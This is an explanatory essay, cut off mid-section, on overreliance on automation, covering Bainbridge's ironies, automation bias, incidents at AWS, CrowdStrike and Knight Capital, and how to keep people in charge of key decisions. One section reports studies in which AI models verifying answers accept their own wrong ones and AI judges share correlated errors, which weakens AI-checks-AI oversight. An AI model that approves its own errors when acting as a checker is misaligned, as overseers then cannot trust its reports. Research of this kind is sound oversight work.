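# Overreliance on automated systems: why it makes organisations fragile, and how to keep people in charge of the decisions that matter

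## What overreliance is, and what is claimed about it

Automation is a machine or program doing work that a person did or could do. Examples include a thermostat that follows one fixed rule, an aircraft's autopilot, a program that scores loan applications, and an AI agent, which plans and carries out a chain of steps with little instruction along the way. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines the term slightly more narrowly, limiting it to functions that a person formerly carried out. Overreliance means trusting automation, or depending on it, more than its reliability or the available fallback justifies. A hospital ward can overrely on a dosing program that is often wrong, or on one that is almost never wrong if no nurse on the shift could work out a dose with the server down.

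In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from the trust people feel. A programmer may distrust a code assistant and still accept its insecure suggestion because the deadline is near. The researchers use "overdependence" only for a lasting pattern in which people substitute a program for their own judgement and learning. The broader definition above covers both overreliance and overdependence, since an organisation can suffer from either without the other.

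Both problems are older than AI. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe how the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In Britain, a faulty accounting system at the Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, point out that people accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence against them, and preferred the unlikely theory that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing.

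### The claim and what would test it

Critics say that organisations that centre on machines are fragile and inefficient. Such an organisation is fragile if, when the automation fails, the damage is greater or the recovery slower than if people had been doing more of the work. It is inefficient if the automation takes more time or money than it appears to save. Either criticism can be true without the other. An automated warehouse may run cheaply for years and then stop altogether, while a claims office may never have a serious failure and still spend more hours checking its software than it once spent on the claims.

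One could test for fragility by making the automation fail in two versions of the same work, one more automated than the other, and comparing the results. Slower detection, slower recovery or larger losses in the more automated version would support the claim, and equal or better recovery would count against it. Which version is preferable also depends on how often each fails. Suppose automation cuts failures from ten a year to one, but the remaining failure causes five times the loss of each earlier one. The yearly loss halves, even though each failure is worse. That reduction matters little where a single failure could do irreparable damage.

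The claim that overreliance makes an organisation inefficient holds where the costs of automation exceed the savings. The savings come from reduced labour and avoided errors. The costs include the hours people spend checking output, their training, the upkeep of a fallback, and the mistakes that nobody caught. Completing a task faster is weak evidence for or against this, because many of the costs fall on another department or in a later year.

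Incident counts are a poor substitute for either test. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models search 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms, and label the cases in which people relied on AI without adequate checking. These cases became more numerous between 2015 and 2025 as deployment spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents. Growing use would produce that pattern even if organisations had not become more fragile, and the database has no comparison with people who did the same work by hand.

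### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument for expecting fragility comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

Her argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to remove him. The designer's own errors can then become a major source of trouble. More importantly, the designer can automate only what he knows how to specify, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks and may get little support for them. Usually he watches the automatic system and takes over in abnormal conditions.

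Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, and then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average.

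The operator also lacks a clear sense of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who must act immediately after hours of passive watching has only minimal information to go on.

Even watching an automated system is hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to detect problems, but it is then unclear who would notice a broken alarm. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

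The deepest difficulty is that the operator has to judge the computer's decisions, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate for the job, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to approve the result.

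Bainbridge also described ways automation can be inefficient. The most successful systems, those that rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training, because ordinary work no longer provides the practice. If a person must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer has to work at a pace and by methods the person can follow, even when these are technically inferior. She cited a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload.

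All this explains how automation could make a system fragile, but does not measure how often it does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the mechanism to AI agents, which produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a user can review them. They argue that the work of oversight itself wears down the abilities it requires. Some of their evidence comes from self-reports and early studies. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan is already running. This is a real difference in the task, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

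### Stages and levels of automation

The phrase "more automation" is too vague for testing claims about overreliance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the levels can differ within one system.

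A drive across town involves all four stages. The first is learning where the traffic is, which a phone can do by gathering data from other phones, or the driver can do by listening to the radio. The second is estimating how long each road will take. The third is choosing a route, and here the level of automation can vary a good deal: the phone may list every route, recommend one, switch to a faster one unless the driver objects, or switch without the driver's approval. The fourth is steering. A driver who uses a navigation app in an ordinary car has heavily automated the first two stages, partly automated the choice of route, and not automated the steering.

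The separation matters because errors in one stage carry into later ones. If the traffic data omit a closed bridge, the estimates and the recommendation will both be wrong, and a driver who makes the final choice will be choosing among bad options. When the machine also selects what a person sees, leaving the choice to that person therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

With stages and levels defined, researchers could compare degrees of automation across experiments. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) pooled such experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies. According to slides on a NASA site, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when the automation performs correctly and greater problems when it fails. This pattern came to be called the "lumberjack effect", after the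 idea that taller trees fall harder. The slides link a poor human response to the loss of situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next), and propose making the automation's workings more visible as a remedy.

This is the nearest thing to a direct test of the fragility claim, and it supports both halves of the trade-off, but researchers dispute how widely it applies. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models of this kind describe how operators behave in complex systems, and want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems of real operating environments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the critics' own work had not properly tested the effect ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). The effect remains credible for individuals in experiments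 but is less certain for a working control room. Applying it to a whole organisation requires further extrapolation, because an organisation has colleagues, procedures and spare capacity that a lone participant lacks, and may share its software with every other organisation in the sector.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

People can also rely on machines too little. Raja Parasuraman, then at the Catholic University of America, and Victor Riley of the Honeywell Technology Center supplied the standard vocabulary in 1997. They defined "use" as an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off, "misuse" as overreliance on it, and "disuse" as neglecting or underusing it. They added "abuse" for designers and managers who automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the machine. Bainbridge's designer commits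 abuse in this sense, which can promote both misuse and disuse by operators.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 per cent of the hours without one. Over 10,000 hours it will sound about 101 times, and about 100 of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is behaving sensibly, except on the one occasion when there is a fault. Disuse can have other causes too. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

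People still underuse current AI. In a question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out correct. The two rates have different bases, so they do not show which error did more harm. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed help rose to 64.5 per cent, so some of what looked like underuse of one AI was misplaced trust in another. The sensible target is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

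Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, like the drivers in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* who followed their navigation systems into rivers. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. Kahn and colleagues illustrate omission with a fatal 2016 car crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, so the case involves disregarding the automation as well as relying on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task,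 the interface and people's accountability. This implies that design can change it, and experiments on the moment of decision support that conclusion.

### Three views of where people belong

A person is in the loop if they must approve each action, and on the loop if they watch and can intervene. Out of the loop means that nobody is involved early enough to affect the outcome. In practice, "human in the loop" has more than one meaning. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the person prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises action, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help train the system. The user of an AI agent may do all three at once.

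Many regulators and employers want a person involved in every consequential decision. The EU's AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues describe it, requires effective human oversight, including the ability to override or disregard a system's output. Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by more junior ones, according to The Straits Times. Human involvement is attractive because people bring context and the public can hold them to account. But machines can work too fast for people to review their output properly, and people tend to trust machines even after a warning. The person who signs off may also be blamed for a system they could not control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

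Others would automate fully wherever the machine performs better than people. Much of Bainbridge's argument supports them. A person who cannot check a decision delays it without making it safer, and for failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge held that a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge held that they should not build the process. But a machine that performs better in tests may not perform better in use, because tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to test, and Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list in advance all the action sequences of a flexible agent. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that variability in human performance, which engineers usually treat as a liability, is an asset, and that few of their solutions would work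 without it.

In the third view, people only set limits on what the machine may do without asking and handle the exceptions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such limits, among other measures, because they save attention for decisions that need human judgement. This seems the most workable of the three views for high volumes of routine work, but it is also the closest to what Bainbridge criticised. The exceptions are rare and difficult, and they reach people who no longer handle ordinary cases. If the machine also decides what counts as an exception, an error of omission can keep a case from reaching anyone.

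Which of these views fits a decision depends largely on how fast it must be made, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a person would notice a mistake. A key decision is one where a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, or one that sets the limits within which the machine acts. For example, setting the amount above which a program needs a person's approval to refund a customer is a key decision, but a single ten-pound refund is not.

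The first task for anyone who designs, runs or audits such a system is to find out what stops working when the automation fails, because that shows where errors do serious harm. The next is to decide which decisions stay with people. Each of those decisions needs a design that makes the person judge rather than merely approve, and there should be no more of them than the available people can handle. The handover from machine to person also needs to be prepared, and the skills and manual fallback it depends on need to be maintained. The decision-maker needs the authority to refuse, and responsibility should rest with whoever has control. The last task is to test the people and the machine together, since both may pass separately and still fail in combination.

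## Find out what stops working when the automation fails

A dependency map lists the automated functions an organisation relies on, what happens when each one fails, and how long people have to respond. A list of safeguards cannot replace it. In 2011 Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but nobody considered what would happen if the program that sent orders to the market malfunctioned. It malfunctioned a year later, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Daniel Hawke, an official at the US stock-market regulator, said in a statement on the case that brokers must ask of every component what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm (Securities and Exchange Commission [SEC], 2013).

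Automation can fail in different ways, so it helps to ask what happens if each function is absent, because a server is down or a supplier has gone out of business, if it is running but wrong, and if an attacker controls it. Past accidents are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker chooses the moment and may also alter the logs and alarms that people would use to notice the attack.

Each answer needs three estimates: how long the failure would take to do harm, how long somebody would take to notice the failure, and how long people would then take to stop the automation or take over the work. People can prevent the harm if noticing and responding together take less time than the failure takes to do harm. Otherwise, they can only limit it, and some other safeguard has to prevent it.

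One example is a hospital ward that uses a program to calculate drug doses. The figures below are invented, but a ward could estimate its own in an afternoon.

| The dosing program is | Time until harm | Time until someone notices | Time to stop it or take over | Can people prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent: the server is down | 30 minutes, when the next urgent dose is due | 1 minute | 15 minutes, with paper charts | Yes |
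| Wrong: it reads pounds as kilograms | 10 minutes, when a nurse gives the injection | Hours, when the patient shows symptoms | 15 minutes | No |
| Under an attacker's control: it alters a few doses and the log | Unknown | Possibly weeks | 15 minutes, if the charts did not come from the same system | Assume not |

The ward copes well when the server goes down but badly when a weight is wrong, even though the program and the nurses are the same in both cases. The ward can also use the table to decide where to spend money. Faster access to paper charts would not help with a wrong weight, which calls for an earlier warning or a pause before the injection.

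People tend to underestimate the third time, which includes finding someone with the authority to act, working out what to switch off, and reaching the tools to do it. Working by hand, for example after a cyberattack, also takes skills and records that may no longer exist, so the map has to cover whatever the fallback depends on.

No organisation can list every way its software might go wrong. The three questions are manageable because they concern the effects of a failure, whatever its cause. Engineers may not foresee the sequence of events that wipes an address record, but they can still ask what would happen if the record were empty.

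### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

That is what happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other organisations. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the failure began in the Northern Virginia region at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025. It started in the automation behind DynamoDB, a database that customers and many of AWS's own services use.

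Computers find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into numerical addresses. The addresses belong to a large and changing set of load balancers, machines that spread incoming traffic. Two programs keep the DNS record up to date. The DNS Planner regularly writes a plan setting out which load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. The DNS Enactor applies each plan, one endpoint (a named address for the service) at a time. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate locations, so updates continue if one fails.

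Two of those copies collided, in this order:

1. The first Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and started on the endpoints. Unusual delays slowed it down.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. The second Enactor took one of them and applied it quickly to every endpoint.
3. The second Enactor then began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
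4. At the same time the first Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and by now the result was out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in force. Every address for the endpoint disappeared.

This was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes finish in an unlucky order. Normally the next plan would have overwritten a bad record. But deleting the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state in which none of the three Enactors could apply an update. The automation could not correct the record, so operators had to.

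New connections to DynamoDB through that endpoint failed at once, so engineers could not have responded quickly enough to prevent the outage and could only shorten it. They identified the DNS record as the source by 12:38 AM, 50 minutes after the failure began. They spent part of their time on internal tools that had failed along with the service and that they needed for the rest of the recovery. By 1:15 AM they had temporary fixes in place, which also repaired those tools. They had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 AM, after two hours and 37 minutes.

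The dependent services took much longer to recover. EC2, which rents out virtual computers, kept its existing machines running but could not launch new ones. A management program holds a "lease" on each physical server and renews it every few minutes through a check that uses DynamoDB. During the outage the leases began to expire. When the database came back, the program tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted selected machines. The leases were back by 5:28 AM.

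A backlog of network settings had built up in the meantime, so newly launched computers started without a working connection. The system that checks the health of load balancers was bringing some of these computers into service, and its checks alternately failed and passed even when the equipment was sound, so it withdrew healthy capacity. AWS's monitoring detected this at 6:52 AM, and engineers switched off the automatic withdrawal at 9:36 AM. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 PM, more than 11 hours after the DNS record was restored. A few customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, had problems until after 4 AM the next day.

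A map should therefore also record what happens when a function comes back and every dependent system tries to use it at once. AWS's account contains two further dependencies that a simple list would miss. Redshift customers in every region temporarily could not run queries with one type of login, because the software relied on a service in Northern Virginia. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but still shut out legitimate users for almost three hours. Its designers had arranged for it to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond, but had not planned for it to respond with invalid data, which is what happened.

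### CrowdStrike, July 2024

AWS's customers chose to build on AWS, but an organisation can also depend on automation it hardly thinks of as part of its operations, such as the channel a supplier uses to update its software.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends its customers' computers small files describing new patterns of attack to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new type of pattern, introduced that February, which was defined with 21 fields even though the code supplying the data provided only 20 values. This did no harm for five months because every pattern of this type had a wildcard, meaning "match anything", in the last field, so the software never read the missing value. On 19 July the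 company sent out a pattern that did use the 21st field. The software tried to read the missing value, went past the end of its list in memory, and crashed Windows.

More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. A computer that keeps restarting has difficulty downloading a fix, and recovery took days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97 per cent of Windows sensors were back online on 24 July and about 99 per cent on 29 July, when the remaining gap was close to the normal weekly variation.

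The company had tested the software. A validator program approved the new file because, like the definition, it assumed 21 inputs. The automated tests used a wildcard in the 21st field, so they could not trigger the fault. A stress test and the first few live releases also succeeded. But CrowdStrike did not release each new file to a small group of machines first.

Even a customer with excellent procedures for testing its own changes could have lost the use of its computers that morning, along with organisations that had nothing in common with it except a supplier. CrowdStrike has since let customers choose where and when these updates arrive. An update channel deserves its own row on a dependency map. The question about an attacker deserves particular care there, because anyone who took over the channel could reach the same machines just as fast.

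### Knight Capital, August 2012

In Knight Capital's case, people were watching as the losses grew. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened. Knight's router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones for the market, still contained an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

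In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch started Power Peg on the eighth server, where it could no longer detect when an order was complete. The router generated more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight eventually lost roughly $10 million for each of those minutes.

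Knight had a warning well before the harm began. From about 8:01 AM, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

Within minutes of the market opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to the system that sent orders. The monitoring tool did not display limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so the staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from and did not know what to stop.

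Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its technology team looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which exposed Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC believed that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the whole event, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Staff could have disconnected the router without first finding the fault. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

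### When two safeguards fail together

CrowdStrike had a validator as well as tests, and AWS had three Enactors. Organisations usually add a second safeguard because both would then have to fail before anything went wrong. If each fails 1 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 per cent of cases, or 100 in a million.

If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, that cause alone disables both in 0.1 per cent of cases. The remaining failures, 0.9 per cent for each safeguard, coincide by chance in about 0.008 per cent of cases (0.009 × 0.009). The total is about 0.11 per cent, or roughly 1,080 in a million, which is about eleven times the first figure. When one fault disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once, it is called a common-cause failure.

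Adding more safeguards hardly helps if they share the same weakness. If two safeguards are fully independent, adding a third would cut joint failures from 100 in a million to one. But when a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, the third only cuts joint failures from about 1,080 in a million to about 1,000, because the shared cause disables all three. Finding and removing that cause prevents far more failures than adding a third safeguard. Engineers have standard checklists for estimating the fraction of failures with a shared cause in industrial equipment, but there is little failure data for estimating it in software.

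AWS's three Enactors were in separate locations, which protected against a power cut at one location. But they ran the same kind of process on the same record, so they offered no protection against a flaw in that process, and having more than one made the race condition possible. CrowdStrike's validator relied on the same wrong count as the file it was checking. On the imaginary ward, a second program that checked each dose against the patient's recorded weight would approve the overdose if the error was in that weight.

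### AI that checks AI

The same arithmetic applies when an organisation uses one AI to check another's work, which is tempting because AI produces output faster than people can review it. The more often the two AIs err in the same places, the less protection the second one adds.

The clearest case is a model that checks itself. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues had six openly available models answer questions about medical images, then asked each model, in a fresh session, whether its answers were correct. On average the models accepted 71 per cent of the wrong answers. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the answer was the model's own than when it came from another model. Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the problem again did not help much, because in 79 per cent of the cases it had got wrong, it made the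 same error or a compatible one. These were small models working on difficult images, so the 71 per cent figure should not be applied to a leading model reviewing an invoice. The preference for their own errors is harder to dismiss, because all six models had it.

Using a different company's model gives less independence than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)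 also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

The pattern holds for more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI "judges" to choose the better of two responses where the right choice was already known. They estimate that *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Their main group had ten judges, made up of five small models with two styles of prompt each. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were right about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At those rates a second judge would repeat about six in ten of the first one's errors, compared with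 fewer than one in ten for an independent judge with the same accuracy.

A second opinion can still be useful when it shares some errors with the first. The majority answer from those three models was right on 93 per cent of the pairs. When the researchers combined leading models with weaker ones, the group's errors were more independent, but its majority answer was slightly less accurate on this test, at 91.5 per cent. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did better, at 71 per cent against 68. An accurate checker that shares some errors with the system it checks can be more useful than a poor one that shares none, but it is a mistake to multiply their error rates as though the errors were independent.

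Evidence on reviewing documents and code is thinner. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by it and one by another company's leading model found 56.7 per cent, which still left more than four in ten undetected. Two reviews by the other model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come mostly from using a stronger reviewer, not from combining different models. The study is small, and its single author could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

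A different type of AI may have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges, and found that their errors were correlated. The study did not establish why, and it covered only two decision models.

An AI and a similar AI that checks it should count as little more than one safeguard on the map until someone has measured how often they fail together. Measuring this takes a set of cases with known answers, and Hossain and colleagues used about 100 to choose between voting methods. A better second safeguard uses different information. For example, running a piece of code tests it in a way that a second reading does not, and Knight could have compared the number of orders leaving its router with the number entering it, which requires no judgement. Similarly, the models' checks in the medical-image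 study became more selective when the researchers turned an answer into one specific visual distinction, had the model look for it without knowing which answer was at stake, and based the verdict on that observation. But the first version of this test caught only 24 per cent of the wrongly accepted answers and overturned 12 per cent of the correct ones.

### What automation prevents

Despite these failures, doing the work by hand is not a real option for a service like DynamoDB. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for it and has to change them whenever it adds capacity or a machine breaks. Before it failed in October, the same automation had been routing traffic around broken hardware, but companies don't publish reports on the outages that automation prevents.

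InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes the consultant Roman Siewko, who put AWS's availability shortly after the October outage at 99.84 per cent over one year and 99.95 per cent over five, or about 14 hours of downtime in the year and 22 in the five years. These figures are rough and come from a LinkedIn post, but they suggest that most of the five years' downtime fell in the year of the outage. AWS has published summaries of 18 major events since April 2011, at least 11 of them in the region that includes Northern Virginia. So the failures are rare and large, and they recur where many customers are concentrated. The "lumberjack" pattern would predict this, but without a hand-run service of the same size for comparison, the record cannot show that automation made matters worse overall.

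Knight's case supports more automation in one respect. The firm relied entirely on people watching a screen to monitor its risk, and a person cannot keep up with a program that makes about 1,500 trades a second. The SEC faulted Knight for having no automatic limit.

The reply is therefore right about whether to automate these functions, but it leaves open how much damage a single failure should be able to do. That depends on choices the designers can still make.

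### Staged rollout, separation and stop controls

A staged rollout sends a change to a few machines first and waits before sending it to more. If CrowdStrike's first group had held one in a hundred of the affected computers, the faulty file would have crashed about 80,000 of them before anybody had to decide whether to continue. The company now releases these files in successive rings, and after each one it waits and collects data on their effects. The waiting delays new protection for most customers, which matters for a product meant to respond to new attacks at what the company calls "operational speed".

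Staging also misses a fault if the early stages do not include the conditions that trigger it. Knight installed its new code over several days, but the trading programme that used the old switch did not start until 1 August, so the forgotten server had no such orders to process before then. CrowdStrike's earlier patterns ran without trouble in live use because none of them needed the 21st value.

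Separation limits how far a fault can travel. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although changes passed slowly to and from Northern Virginia. Such copies cost money and can be out of date when a customer needs them. Separation also makes ordinary management harder. AWS uses a single DNS plan for a whole region because, it says, this greatly simplifies managing capacity that several endpoints share. A second supplier gives more protection than a second copy from the same one, but it adds another contract, another set of skills and another source of faults. One overlooked connection can also remove the benefit of separation, as it did for Redshift customers outside Northern Virginia.

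Stop controls halt or slow the automation when it passes a limit. They are the main defence when harm comes faster than people can act. A cap on Knight's total exposure, linked to the router, would have cut off the orders without anyone having to understand Power Peg. The drawback is that a stop control sometimes stops things that were working. AWS's health checks were a safeguard of this kind, and on 20 October they removed working equipment from service until engineers turned the checks off. AWS's response is another stop control, which limits how much capacity a load balancer can remove in this way.

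Halting an automated system is safe only where doing nothing is safe. A broker that stops trading for an hour loses some business, but a hospital ward cannot go an hour without giving drugs, so its staff need another way to work out doses as soon as the system stops. Both need to set the threshold for stopping before a failure, because nobody will have time to debate it during one. A threshold that limits the worst loss will also cause some false stops, and people should decide how many to accept, even if a machine carries out the stop.

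## Decide which decisions stay with people

Function allocation is the division of tasks and decisions between people and machines. It often happens by default, when engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. A better approach is to ask, for each decision on the dependency map, whether a person would improve it.

### Fitts's list and its critics

The best-known method for dividing work between people and machines is to give each task to whichever does it better. It dates from 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were working on air traffic control, listed the strengths of each. They judged people better at recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines faster and better at calculation and routine repetition. Engineers call the method MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

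Some of the entries are out of date. Recognising patterns was a human strength in 1951, but software can now read some medical images about as well as a specialist. Updating the list would fix that. Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a more basic objection in 2002, that automating a task changes the human work that remains. Suppose a clerk checks invoices and pays them, and a program takes over all but the odd ones. The clerk is spared the routine work and still judges the odd invoices, but she now also has to watch the program for mistakes, and she no longer sees the ordinary invoices that taught her what an odd one looks like. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) summarises the criticism as people getting the leftover tasks and the monitoring, which is close to Bainbridge's point.

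The 2023 paper also objects that the list treats abilities as fixed. In a wildfire or a military operation, who can do a task best depends on what each person or machine can see at that moment, and members of good human teams step in and out of each other's roles. The paper argues that people and AI should share tasks this way too, though it accepts that their relative strengths still matter. This argument is theoretical and has little field evidence to support it. Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, reviewed several schemes that reassign tasks according to workload, trust or risk, but researchers had tested most of them only in simulations.

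A list of strengths is therefore only a first guess. An organisation needs to compare the machine alone, the person alone and the two together, each doing the job they would have in practice.

### Six criteria

It would take too long to run that comparison for every decision, but six criteria settle many of the easier cases.

Whether a person should make a decision depends partly on the stakes, whether anyone can undo it, and how much time there is. High stakes justify putting more effort into a decision, but they are not by themselves a reason to give it to a person. If the person makes more mistakes than the machine, those mistakes do the most harm when the stakes are high. If a mistake is easy to undo, the machine can act first and people can deal with complaints afterwards. Asking someone who has no time to understand the situation only adds delay.

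An unfamiliar situation is a reason to leave a decision with people, though not a conclusive one. AI learns from past cases and can perform worse when conditions differ from those in its training data. Some recent models cope well with unfamiliar tasks, but an organisation has no record of how often they fail at them. Checking is easiest when a mistake is visible in the result, such as a wrong name on a letter. Nobody can tell just by looking at a forecast of next year's sales whether it is right.

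The best reason to involve a person in a decision is that they have information the machine lacks. A nurse, for example, may see that a patient is much too thin for the recorded weight. A reviewer who sees only the machine's inputs has less to add.

A bank's fraud controls show how the criteria can point in different directions within one system:

| | Block a suspicious card payment | Close a customer's account | Set the risk score that triggers a block |
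|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Usually low | High: the customer may be unable to pay rent | High: it affects every customer |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, in minutes | Yes, but perhaps too late | Yes, but only for future payments |
| Time available | Under a second | Days | Weeks |
| Novelty | Usually low | Often high | High when criminals change their methods |
| Can a person check it? | Not in time | Yes, from documents | Yes, against past cases |
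| Information the machine lacks | Whether the customer made the payment | The customer's explanation | How much inconvenience the bank will accept |
| Who should decide? | The machine | A person | A person |

In the first column, the customer has the missing information. A bank employee reviewing the block would not have it, so a text message to the customer is more useful than a reviewer. The law may also require a person for some decisions, whatever the criteria suggest.

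### When a reviewer is worth adding

For decisions that the criteria do not settle, a short calculation shows whether a reviewer helps. A reviewer can catch the machine's errors but can also reject a correct output (a wrongful override).

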